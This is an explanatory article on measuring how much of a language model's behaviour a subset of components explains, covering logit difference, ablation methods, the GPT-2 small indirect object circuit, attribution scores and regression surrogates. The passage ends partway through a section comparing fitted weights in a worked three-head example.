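# Measuring how much of a language model's behaviour a subset of components explains

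## What it means for components to explain a behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Many of the field's results are claims that a few parts of a language model account for something the model does. A researcher might claim that 26 parts of a small model account for its choice of the right name at the end of a sentence. "Account for" can mean several things, and a set of parts can pass a test for one meaning and fail a test for another.

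### How a model turns text into scores

A language model predicts how a text continues, for example what follows "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a stack of layers then adds to these vectors step by step. GPT-2 small has 12 such layers and 124 million parameters, and *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still used it as a test case.

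Each layer holds attention heads and an MLP layer (a small feed-forward network; MLP stands for multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between tokens. At each position it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, and it copies a mixture of their information to the current position according to those weights. The MLP layer works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector already there, so that, for one token at layer *l*,

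vector after layer *l* = vector before layer *l* + attention output + MLP output.

The residual stream is the running sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, but which layers "read" from and "write" to. The paper also shows that the attention heads within a layer run independently and that their outputs add up, so a researcher can study one head as a unit. Here, a component is any part of the model that a researcher can remove or replace on its own, such as an attention head or an MLP layer.

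After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix, the unembedding, and obtains one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. For any two tokens the total cancels, which gives

P(Mary) / P(John) = e^(logit of Mary − logit of John).

The exponent on the right is the logit difference, the model's score for the correct token minus its score for a chosen wrong one. When the logit difference is zero, the model assigns the two tokens equal probability.

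Researchers prefer this logit difference to the raw probability of "Mary" for several reasons. A component that raises both names equally doesn't affect the choice between them, and it drops out of the difference, as Rai and colleagues point out. Probability can also fail to reveal components that push against the correct answer, a problem that *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) examines. Finally, removing components shrinks the residual stream, and the model's final normalisation step then inflates the logits together. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, therefore measures damage by the gap between two logits, where a shift common to all of them cancels.

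Because the final vector is a sum, the logit difference is a sum too. Each component has a direct contribution, the part of the score that it adds itself and not through later components:

direct contribution = component's output · (unembedding vector of Mary − unembedding vector of John),

where the dot stands for the inner product of the two vectors. GPT-2 rescales the final vector just before the unembedding, so these terms add up correctly only if the researcher uses the scale factor from that particular run.

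### A task and a proposed circuit

The sentence about Mary and John comes from a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues called indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Each sentence introduces two people, then names one of them again (the subject, John) as the person giving something away. The correct continuation is the other name (the indirect object, Mary). Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the indirect object and the subject, and it scored the indirect object higher 99.3% of the time. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) translates a difference of 3.5 into odds of about 33 to 1 for the correct name.

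The mean probability of the correct name was only 49%. Given the odds between the two names, the subject's name can account for very little of the remaining 51%, so most of it must go to other words. The logit difference therefore measures only the choice between the two names and leaves out how the model comes to predict a name at all.

Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do most of this work. They searched backwards from the output. For each head they replaced its direct contribution with the one it makes on a sentence with three unrelated names, and they noted which replacements changed the logit difference most. Then they looked for earlier heads that influence the ones they had found. They sorted the heads into seven types, listed here roughly in the order in which information passes through them:

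- Two previous token heads copy information about a token to the position after it.
- Three duplicate token heads work at the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name has occurred before.
- Four induction heads produce the same signal by a different route, using what the previous token heads wrote.
- Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
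- Three name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.
- Two negative name mover heads write in the opposite direction and lower the logit difference. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging limits the model's loss when it is wrong.
- Eight backup name mover heads take over the copying when a researcher removes the regular name movers.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes this as one of the earliest and best-known examples of circuit analysis. A circuit here is a set of components together with the connections between them. When the connections do not matter, the plainer term "selected set" refers to the components that a researcher claims account for the behaviour. The complement is every component outside that set.

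Testing a claim about a circuit requires knowing which components the claim covers. Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads and left the MLP layers running in all their main experiments. When they removed every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task. Their claim is therefore that the 26 heads suffice for most of the behaviour while the MLP layers keep working. The circuit's size also depends on what is counted. It contains 18% of the heads, but the paper reports 1.1% because it counts pairs of a head and a token position, and each head in the circuit matters only at particular positions.

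The claim also concerns only one model. He and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture, trained identically to one another except for the random seed. All six chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. The smallest set of heads that could carry the answer from one prompt to another contained three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models. Researchers therefore can't tell from good performance on the task which heads produce it, and have to intervene inside the model to find out.

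### Removing a component

The usual intervention is ablation, in which a researcher replaces a component's output during a run, lets all later components recompute, and measures how the logit difference changes. As Oskin notes, a transformer has no null value for a component, so an ablation has to put something in its place, and even leaving the output out is a choice of replacement. Three kinds of replacement are common.

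Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero, so the component adds nothing to the residual stream. If a head writes roughly the same vector on every prompt, later components may depend on that constant, and removing it can disturb them for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation and suspected this cause. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also describes zero as an arbitrary value for the model. Its main experiments still use zero ablation, but it repeats them with averages as a check.

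Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a collection of prompts, the reference distribution. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on one other prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that both methods delete the information that varies across the reference distribution and keep what is constant. With resampling, this holds only over many draws, because any single draw adds information specific to another prompt.

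Suppose a head adds 2, 4 and 6 to the logit difference on three prompts. Zero ablation changes all three values to 0. Mean ablation, with the same three prompts as the reference distribution, changes them all to 4. Resample ablation might change them to 6, 2 and 4. Mean ablation preserves the head's average contribution but removes its variation across prompts.

The reference distribution determines what information an ablation removes. Wang and colleagues computed their averages over sentences with the same grammar but three different names, so no name was repeated. If they had averaged over the task's own sentences, the ablation would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice, which is true of every sentence in the task and is half the solution. They also averaged separately within each template, so that each position kept its grammatical role.

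An average can still be an unusual value for the model. Rai and colleagues give the example of outputs that lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre, where no output falls. Resampling avoids this problem for a single component because the replacement is a value the model actually produced.

### Four meanings of "explains"

On the weakest reading, components explain a behaviour if their outputs track the model's output across prompts. A researcher checks this without intervening on the model, by recording the components' direct contributions on many prompts and seeing whether they rise and fall with the logit difference. The history of attention research gives a reason for caution about relying on observation alone. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts how researchers once took a head's attention weights as evidence of what a model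 relied on. Experiments published in 2019 showed that very different attention patterns could yield the same predictions, and that removing the heads with the highest average attention weights did not always do the most harm. Direct contributions are better evidence than attention weights because they are terms in the sum that makes up the score, but they miss a component's effects through other components. For example, an S-inhibition head matters because it changes where the name movers attend, and its direct contribution can be small.

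In a stronger sense, components explain a behaviour if we can predict what removing them will do. The simplest rule subtracts the direct contributions of the removed components. This rule is inaccurate because the other terms in the sum also change when a component is removed. A change to the stream at one layer alters the input of every later layer, and *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the additive form of the stream therefore guarantees nothing about the effect of an intervention. Oskin compared the rule's predictions with the actual effects in a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, counting single MLP units and single channels of attention heads as components. When he removed the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors to a prediction, the logit of the predicted token fell by only 42 to 50% of their summed contributions, because the remaining components offset the rest.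 A better rule has to account for such interactions, and there are many of them. Keeping or ablating each of 26 heads gives about 67 million combinations.

Components can predict a behaviour even if they are a minor part of the mechanism, so a researcher may also ask whether they are enough to produce it on their own. To test this, the researcher keeps the selected components, removes the others, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. By Wang and colleagues' measure, their 26 heads preserve 87% of the mean logit difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates the difference between being enough and being necessary with two components that feed a third. If the third works only when both inputs are intact (an AND gate), each input is necessary but not enough. If it works when either input is intact (an OR gate), each is enough but not necessary.

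The OR gate also shows why a researcher has to check whether other components do the same work. Someone who keeps one of the two inputs and ablates the other finds the behaviour intact, and may conclude that the remaining input is the whole mechanism when it is only half. Removing components one at a time does not expose the mistake, because removing either input alone has no effect. Kadem and Zheng conclude that when components duplicate one another, the importance of each depends on which others are present.

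Oskin's measurements show that the size of an explanation depends on the question, even for the same model. At the median, 53 components carried 90% of a prediction's logit, counted by signed contribution. Removing the 13 largest contributors was enough to change the predicted token. Eight components could produce the token with every other component at that position set to zero, whereas 8 random ones never did in 115 predictions. When Oskin searched for such a set from two different starting points, the two resulting sets had no component in common in a fifth of cases. His figures come from zero ablation at a single position, with the rest of the sentence running normally, so they don't estimate how many components are needed for the whole computation.

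### The three-head example

We can apply every measure to the same components and check the arithmetic by hand in a small invented model. Its prompts differ only in signal strength *s*, which can be pictured as how clearly the prompt marks the right name. The values of *s* are 1, 2 and 3, all equally common. The only components that write directly to the logit difference are three heads, and their contributions add without rescaling.

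Head A writes 2*s*, like a name mover. Head C writes −0.5*s* and so works against the answer, like a negative name mover. Head B is a backup head, which takes over a function only when the head that normally performs it is gone. It writes 0 while A is present and 1.5*s* when a researcher zero-ablates A.

| | *s* = 1 | *s* = 2 | *s* = 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, intact model | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
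| Head B, intact model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head C, intact model | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Output of the intact model | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Head B after zero ablation of A | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |

The intact output is 2*s* + 0 − 0.5*s* = 1.5*s*, with a mean of 3. The last row contains the same numbers by coincidence. It shows only what B writes, which is three quarters of what A wrote before. Head C subtracts 0.5*s* whichever of the other heads is present, and removing C changes neither A nor B.

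In the invented model, B stays at exactly zero on every prompt until A is removed, so no record of the intact model shows what B can do. This all-or-nothing switch is a simplification. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most of the compensating heads they tested in GPT-2 small respond in proportion to how much of the signal an intervention removes.

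## Comparing the output with what the components write

A researcher can test the weakest sense of "explains" without ablation, by comparing the components' direct contributions with the logit difference across many prompts. The result depends heavily on the choice of measure. In the three-head example, head C gets the best possible value on one common measure and about −11 on a closely related one.

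### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution is the standard way to compute these contributions. It is complicated by the layer norm, the normalisation step just before the unembedding. GPT-2's version subtracts the mean of the final vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weight matrices. They can't fold in the division because σ depends on all the components' outputs together.

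Direct logit attribution gets round the problem by treating σ as a fixed number for each prompt:

1. Run the model on the prompt. Save σ and every component's output at the last token.
2. Subtract the unembedding vector of the wrong token ("John") from that of the correct token ("Mary"), with the layer norm's learned weights already folded in. Call the result *d*.
3. For each component, compute the direct contribution as (component's output · *d*) / σ.
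4. Add up the results for all heads and MLP layers, together with the terms for the embedding and the model's fixed biases.

The total in step 4 equals the logit difference, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, the researcher has missed a term or used the wrong scale.

### What the frozen scale leaves out

A component's direct contribution, calculated with σ held fixed, may not predict the effect of removing that component. Suppose a model divides its final vector by the vector's length, σ, and its logit difference is ten times the first coordinate of the result. Two components each write (3, 4), so the final vector is (6, 8), its length is 10, and the logit difference is 6. With σ held at 10, each component has a direct contribution of 3, half of the total. But if a researcher removes one component and recalculates σ, the vector becomes (3, 4), its length is 5, and the logit difference is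 still 10 × 3/5 = 6.

Baroni and colleagues measured the size of this gap in GPT-2 small. They computed each attention head's direct effect by subtracting the head's output from the final vector, recomputing the normalisation and measuring the change in the correct next token's logit. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the frozen-scale figures differed from the direct effects by 49% of the effects' average size. In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without layer norms, the gap was zero. Fine-tuning with the layer norms in place left it at 58%, so fine-tuning alone did not close it. Because they measured a single logit, the 49% does not directly apply to the difference between two names' logits.

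The errors arise because removing one component usually amplifies the others through the shared scale, as *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimated that this amplification makes up for around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect, averaged across many layers and measured on the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, zero-ablating a last-layer head sometimes raised the logit difference even though the head's direct effect was positive.

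The gap can be much smaller under other interventions. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues replaced components' outputs in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, with outputs from other prompts. A single replacement changed the final scale only a little, because the last few layers supply most of it. The researchers warn that the approximation may fail when zero-ablating components in those layers.

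Even an exact direct effect leaves out what a component does through later layers. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes this indirect effect as a separate term in the logits. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) explains that a later head can amplify or cancel what an earlier one wrote, so the earlier head's score may be too low or even have the wrong sign. It adds that a later MLP layer can turn a vector unrelated to the answer into one that favours it, which no linear projection of the original vector will detect.

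The scale σ affects any comparison across prompts, because it differs from prompt to prompt and divides both the output and every contribution. If a head always writes 1 before scaling and the model's total before scaling is always 3, the head contributes 1 to a logit difference of 3 when σ is 1, and 0.5 to a logit difference of 1.5 when σ is 2. The contribution and the logit difference are perfectly correlated even though the head does not respond to anything in the prompt. A researcher can check for this by recomputing both with one average scale for all prompts.

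### Five scores for a selected set

To score a selected set, let *c* be the sum of its members' direct contributions on a prompt, and let *y* be the logit difference on the same prompt. The covariance, Cov(*c*, *y*), is the average over prompts of the product of their deviations from their means. The variance, Var, is the covariance of a quantity with itself, and the standard deviation, SD, is the square root of the variance.

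| Score | Formula | Effect of adding a constant to *c* | Effect of doubling *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the mean | mean(*c*) / mean(*y*) | changes | doubles |
| Covariance share | Cov(*c*, *y*) / Var(*y*) | none | doubles |
| Pearson correlation, *r* | Cov(*c*, *y*) / (SD(*c*) × SD(*y*)) | none | none |
| R² without refitting | 1 − Σ(*y* − *c*)² / Σ(*y* − mean(*y*))² | changes | changes |
| R² after refitting | 1 − Σ(*y* − *a* − *bc*)² / Σ(*y* − mean(*y*))² | none | none |

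In the last row, *a* and *b* are the intercept and slope that minimize the squared error. The slope is Cov(*c*, *y*) / Var(*c*), and R² equals *r*². Squaring removes the sign, so a set that is negatively correlated with the output can fit as well as one that is positively correlated.

The share of the mean measures how much of the average preference the set supplies, and the covariance share measures how much of the variation between prompts it supplies. The two can differ greatly. If the average logit difference is 3 and a head writes exactly 3 on every prompt, its share of the mean is 100% and its covariance share is 0%.

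This matters for indirect object identification, where GPT-2 small almost always prefers the right name, so variation in the logit difference mostly reflects how strongly the model prefers it. A researcher interested in which name the model prefers can subtract in a fixed order, such as "Mary" minus "John", and include sentences where "John" is correct. The head that always adds 3 to the right answer then contributes 3 on some prompts and −3 on others, so its contribution varies with the output.

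Both shares sum to 100% over all the terms, because the terms sum to the output. However, an individual share can be negative or exceed 100%. A component that works against the answer has a negative share of the mean, so the other terms' shares sum to more than 100%. A component whose contribution falls as the output rises has a negative covariance share.

Without refitting, R² compares the average square of the error *y* − *c* with the variance of the output. This error is what the complement and the fixed terms contribute. R² reaches 1 only if the error is zero on every prompt, and it has no lower limit. With refitting, R² reaches 1 if some straight line maps the contributions exactly to the output.

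### The three heads compared

In the three-head example the output is 1.5, 3 and 4.5, and the squared deviations from its mean add up to 4.5. The five scores give:

| Selected set | Share of the mean | Covariance share | *r* | R² without refitting | R² after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 133% | 133% | 1 | 0.22 | 1 (slope 0.75) |
| B | 0% | 0% | undefined | −6 | 0 |
| C | −33% | −33% | −1 | −11.44 | 1 (slope −3) |
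| A and C | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 (slope 1) |

Head A writes 2, 4 and 6, which overshoots the output by 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The squares of these errors add up to 3.5, so R² without refitting is 1 − 3.5/4.5 = 0.22. A slope of 0.75 removes the overshoot and raises R² to 1. A head that wrote half as much as A (1, 2 and 3) would fall short by the same amounts and also score 0.22, so the score does not show whether the contributions are too large or too small. Most of A's squared error comes from its average being too high, so fitting only an intercept, with the slope left at 1, raises R² to 0.89.

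Head C lowers the logit difference on every prompt. Used as a prediction of the output, its contribution has errors of 2, 4 and 6, and R² is 1 − 56/4.5 = −11.44. Refitting multiplies this contribution by −3, which turns −0.5*s* into 1.5*s* and raises R² to 1. A refitted R² should be reported with its slope, because R² alone doesn't show that C lowers the logit difference.

The two shares agree in every row because each contribution in this example is proportional to *s*. If A wrote 4, 6 and 8 instead, and another component cancelled the extra 2, A's share of the mean would rise to 200% and its R² without refitting would drop to −5.11. Its covariance share, correlation and refitted R² would not change.

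The set containing A and C scores perfectly in every column, and adding the silent backup head B changes none of the scores.

### Fitting several heads at once

A researcher can also give each head its own coefficient and fit

predicted output = *a* + *b*₁*c*₁ + *b*₂*c*₂ + …

The logit difference is the sum of the components' direct contributions, so the correct coefficient for each is known in advance to be 1. Fitted coefficients differ from 1 when the regression omits some components and the coefficients of the remaining heads partly account for them. For example, A's slope is 0.75 because C cancels a quarter of A's contribution. The fit can still show whether a few heads carry enough information to predict the output, but it can mislead in several ways.

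Adding a head never lowers R² on the prompts used for the fit, even if the head writes only noise. With *k* heads writing independent, normally distributed noise and *n* prompts, the expected R² is *k*/(*n* − 1), so 20 such heads and 50 prompts give 0.41 on average. All 144 heads of GPT-2 small could fit 145 prompts perfectly, provided no head's contribution was an exact combination of the others'. Researchers can avoid this inflation by estimating the coefficients on some prompts and computing R² on others, where noise heads score around zero or below. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for a different regression, which predicts a model's output from which heads are ablated.

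Heads that do similar jobs also produce collinear contributions, meaning that one is nearly a multiple or a combination of the others. In the three-head example, C is always −¼ of A, so the regression has no unique solution. The coefficient pairs (1, 1), (0.75, 0), (0, −3) and (2, 5) for A and C all fit perfectly, with an R² of 1. Dropping either head also leaves R² at 1, so neither the coefficients nor the change in R² shows what each head contributes.

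Distinguishing these fits requires prompts on which the ratio of A to C changes, because all of them remain correct on new prompts with the same ratio. Suppose A writes 4 on such a prompt and C writes −2, which makes the output 2. The fit that used A alone predicts 3, and the fit that used C alone predicts 6. Of the coefficients that fit the original prompts, only 1 and 1 give the right answer. In a real model, the collinearity is rarely exact, and the coefficients usually vary widely from one sample of prompts to the next. Fitting two halves of the prompts separately and comparing the coefficients reveals this variation.

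Prompts built from templates, like the sentences for indirect object identification, create another problem, because a model may be more confident on some templates than on others whichever names fill them. For example, the output might be 1, 2 and 3 on three prompts from one template, and 7, 8 and 9 on three from another. If a head writes 2 on every prompt from the first template and 8 on every prompt from the second, its R² over all six prompts is 0.93, with or without refitting, even though it does not respond to what varies within a template.

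Testing on held-out prompts won't reveal this if they come from the same two templates. To detect it, the researcher can compute R² within templates, by subtracting each template's mean from both the output and the contributions before scoring. The imagined head's contributions then become zero on all six prompts, and R² falls to 0. Holding out whole templates instead tests whether a relation fitted on some sentence forms carries over to new ones. Differences between templates are evidence if the claim is about why the model is more confident on some sentence forms than on others, but they confound a claim about how it distinguishes the two names.

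### Measurements in trained models

The best-known correlation in this literature relates attention heads' attention to their own outputs, not to the model's output. Wang and colleagues suspected that the name mover heads they had found copy whatever name they attend to. On 500 samples, they compared a head's attention to a name with the inner product of the head's output and that name's unembedding vector, and found a correlation above 0.81. This is good evidence about what the heads do with the names they attend to, but it doesn't estimate how much of the logit difference they explain, because the comparison leaves out all the other components. The inner products also leave out the final layer norm's scaling, though the researchers got similar correlations when they tried ways of approximating it.

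"Interpretability in the Wild" supports the hypothesis that name mover heads copy names with a test that doesn't depend on where a head attends. The test takes the model's internal state at a name, passes it through the head's weights as if the head attended only to that name, and checks whether the name is among the top five logits. It was more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, and less than 20% of the time for an average head. With the sign of their weights reversed, the negative name movers reached 98%, against 12% for an average head.

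Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used direct logit attribution to study how a model recalls facts. They gave Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations. They kept only prompts where the right answer had one of the model's ten highest logits. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so they could further split each head's contribution into a part from the subject ("The Colosseum") and a part from the relation ("is in the country of").

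Some heads drew at least ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. These subject heads raise the scores of facts about the subject even when they are irrelevant to the prompt. For example, they raise "basketball" on a prompt about Michael Jordan's country. Relation heads, for which the ratio is reversed, raise many countries at once, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers behave much like relation heads. The right answer gets the highest score because it is the only one that all of these components raise. The researchers call this an additive mechanism, meaning that several different kinds of component each push towards the answer, and their sum produces it where most of them would fail alone.

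One example is a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the score if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed bias subtracts 1.5, so only multiples of 6 score above zero. The first part has a covariance share of 53% over all whole numbers and the second has 47%, but the model needs both to identify multiples of 6.

In the additive account, a component's share also depends on which quantity the researcher attributes. A relation head that raises the logits of France and Italy equally has a sizeable share of the mean if the researcher measures France's logit against the vocabulary average, but no share if the researcher measures France's logit minus Italy's. Chughtai and colleagues make this criticism of the work on indirect object identification. They are also cautious about their own result, noting that they did not measure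 how important each mechanism is, that their data set was small, and that the boundaries between the types of head are somewhat arbitrary.

The Chinchilla study applied the method to a much larger model in the same year. Lieberum and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions from six topics of a standard exam benchmark. They measured how much each component contributed to the difference between the correct letter's logit and the average logit of A, B, C and D. The model has 5,200 components, since each of its 80 layers has 64 heads and one MLP layer. Averaged over 128 prompts, 45 of them (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the summed positive contributions. The researchers left negative contributions out of the denominator, so the 80% is not a share of the mean logit difference. By the same rule, head A in the three-head example would score 100% instead of 133%.

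They then measured the total effect of each of the 45 components, including its effect through later layers, by replacing its output with its output on another question. The total effects followed the direct contributions "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct contributions had clearly smaller total effects, which the researchers could not fully explain. By contrast, one head in layer 24 had a large total effect because later heads depend on the information it moves to the end of the prompt. When the researchers replaced all 45 outputs together, the model recovered most of its performance on the question those outputs came from.

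In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) asked the narrower question of how much of one head's effect their description of it covers. The head, number 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, is one of the two negative name movers. They found that on ordinary text, when earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, the head lowers that word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it lowers the logit of a second "love".

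To test the description, they removed everything the head writes directly to the output except what fits it. They measured the damage by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and compared it with the damage from mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect:

effect explained = 1 − (average divergence when only the described behaviour remains) / (average divergence after mean ablation).

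The result was 76.9%. Like R², the formula divides the error of an explanation by the error of a baseline, but it concerns one head's effect on the predictions and measures error differently. The 76.9% therefore cannot be compared with an R² of 0.77 for a set of heads.

When McDougall and colleagues replaced divergence with the change in the model's loss (its penalty for giving the actual next word a low probability), the description explained 82% of the net change but only 45% of the absolute change. The head worsens almost as many predictions as it improves, and errors in the two directions cancel in a net figure, as they can in a share of the mean. They also applied the same test to the other heads in the last three layers. None scored as high, but many passed 50%, including heads that do not suppress copying, so those scores are a better baseline for the 76.9% than zero.

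Recent papers give few figures for explained variance by head, and those figures measure different quantities. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) reports a "relative variance" for each head, which is the variance of the head's output divided by that output's average squared length. This measures how strongly the head's output responds when one part of the prompt changes, and it doesn't take the model's output into account. If we treat the direct contributions in the three-head example as the heads' whole outputs, A and C both have a relative variance of 14%, although they push the model's output in opposite directions.

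The nearest match comes from transformers trained on number theory, not language. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained 50 two-layer transformers to sort elliptic curves, a type of equation, into two classes. Direct logit attribution showed that the attention heads together account for less than 15% of the variance in the difference between the two class logits, while the last MLP layer dominates. These models read their answer from a special token that is identical for every curve, and only attention can bring information about the curve to it. The heads' small direct share is therefore a poor measure of how much the models depend on them.

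Konda's neuron-level results also show that refitting can raise the score. He measured how well 20 neurons of the last MLP layer separate the two classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A newly fitted classifier scored 0.992, while adding up the neurons' contributions with the model's own weights scored 0.956. With very few neurons, this sum scored close to chance. A refitted score measures the information available in the components, which can be more than the model extracts from them.

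## Predicting the effect of removing components

A regression on what the components write describes the intact model, but it does not predict what the model would do without some of them. To predict that, a researcher can fit a surrogate model, a simple function with one input for each component. The input is 1 if the component is kept and 0 if it is ablated. The function estimates the logit difference or another score.

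The simplest surrogate is linear. It gives each component a fixed weight and predicts the model's behaviour by adding the weights of the kept components to an intercept (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025, *Learning to Attribute with Attention*). Researchers read each weight as that component's contribution. For 26 heads, 26 weights and an intercept are used to predict the results of about 67 million combinations of kept and removed heads. These predictions can be accurate only if the effect of removing several heads is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one.

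### Regression on random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, fit a linear surrogate with a procedure they call COAR (component attribution via regression). It handles one input at a time:

1. Choose an ablation method and the share of components to remove in each run, for example 5%.
2. Pick a random subset of that size, ablate it, run the model on the input and record the output.
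3. Repeat step 2 many thousands of times with new subsets.
4. Regress the recorded outputs on the keep-or-remove vectors.
5. Test the fitted weights on random subsets that the regression has not seen.

Step 4 finds the intercept *b* and the weights *w* that minimize

Σ (*b* + *w* · *x* − *y*)²,

where the sum runs over all draws, *x* is the list of ones and zeros for a draw, and *y* is the model's output in that draw. In step 5, Shah and colleagues compute the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual outputs for each input, and then average over inputs. Because a correlation ignores constant errors, it doesn't test whether the predictions have the right level.

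The draws determine only the differences between weights, because every draw removes the same number of components. Adding 1 to every weight and lowering the intercept to match leaves all the fitted predictions unchanged. To determine the weights themselves, a researcher has to vary the number of removed components or penalize large weights.

Shah and colleagues worked mainly with image classifiers and tested two language models in an appendix. Their components are much smaller than attention heads. In the ResNet image models, each component is a single filter, and in the language models it is a vector of weights or a block of ten such vectors. They ablated components by setting their weights to zero. For the classifiers, they measured the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. This resembles the logit difference, except that the competing answer can change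 from run to run.

| Model | Components | Removed per draw | Draws per input | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 small (text) | 64,512 | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2 (text) | 55,552 | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 |

GPT-2 small predicted the next token in 1,000 short stories, and the researchers averaged its score over each story's tokens. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, answered 500 yes-or-no questions about a passage. The researchers also tested the same weights with other shares of the components removed. With 5% removed, the correlation was 0.83 for GPT-2 and 0.58 for Phi-2. With 1% removed, it was 0.89 for GPT-2 and 0.66 for Phi-2.

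Squaring a correlation gives the R² after refitting. A correlation of 0.85 corresponds to an R² of about 0.72. Phi-2's correlation of 0.66 corresponds to about 0.44, so the additive surrogate leaves more than half of the variation in that model unexplained. Shah and colleagues say there was no obvious reason to expect a sum of fixed effects to work in models with so many non-linear interactions. Their results also don't show whether whole attention heads behave additively, because removing 2.5% of GPT-2's weight vectors damages many heads slightly, while ablating a head removes all of its output.

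The procedure takes a lot of compute because every draw requires a full run of the model. Fewer draws can be enough. With a fifth as many, the correlation for ResNet-18 fell only from 0.7 to 0.65. But the weights apply to a single input, so each new input needs a new regression. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who study which parts of a prompt influence a model's answer, avoid repeating the regression by training a rule that computes the weights for new prompts from the model's attention.

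Researchers usually care about subsets chosen for a reason, rather than random ones. Shah and colleagues therefore also used the weights to choose which components to ablate. They compared each filter's weights on 10 images of chain-link fences with its weights on 50 random images, and ablated the eight filters that mattered most for the fences relative to the random images. ResNet-50's accuracy on that class fell from 66% to 20%, while its overall accuracy held steady. This suggests the weights also help predict the effect of removing chosen sets, at least when the sets are small.

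### How a head's weight depends on the other heads

A way to get weights with less compute is to remove each component alone and record how far the output drops. Adding up the drops gives a prediction for larger ablations. Shah and colleagues compared this method with COAR, which fits the weights by regression. On ResNet-50 with 5% of components removed, the sums had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual outputs, against 0.65 for COAR. The three other methods they compared did worse than both.

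The three-head example shows what removing one head at a time can miss. Take the prompt with signal strength *s* = 2, and let *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 if heads A, B and C are kept and 0 if a researcher zero-ablates them. Head A writes 4 and head C writes −1. Head B, the backup, writes 3 if A is gone and 0 otherwise. The output is

4*a* + 3*b* − 3*ab* − *c*,

where the term −3*ab* cancels B's contribution while A is present. With all three heads the output is 3. Without A it is 2, so A gets a score of 1. Without B it is still 3, so B gets a score of 0. Without C it rises to 4, so C gets −1.

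Now suppose that a researcher runs a regression instead, and that each draw removes every head independently with the same probability. With enough draws, the weights and the fit are:

| Method | A | B | C | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one head at a time | 1 | 0 | −1 | |
| Regression, 10% removed | 1.3 | 0.3 | −1 | 0.77 |
| Regression, 50% removed | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.81 |
| Regression, 75% removed | 3.25 | 2.25 | −1 | 0.91 |

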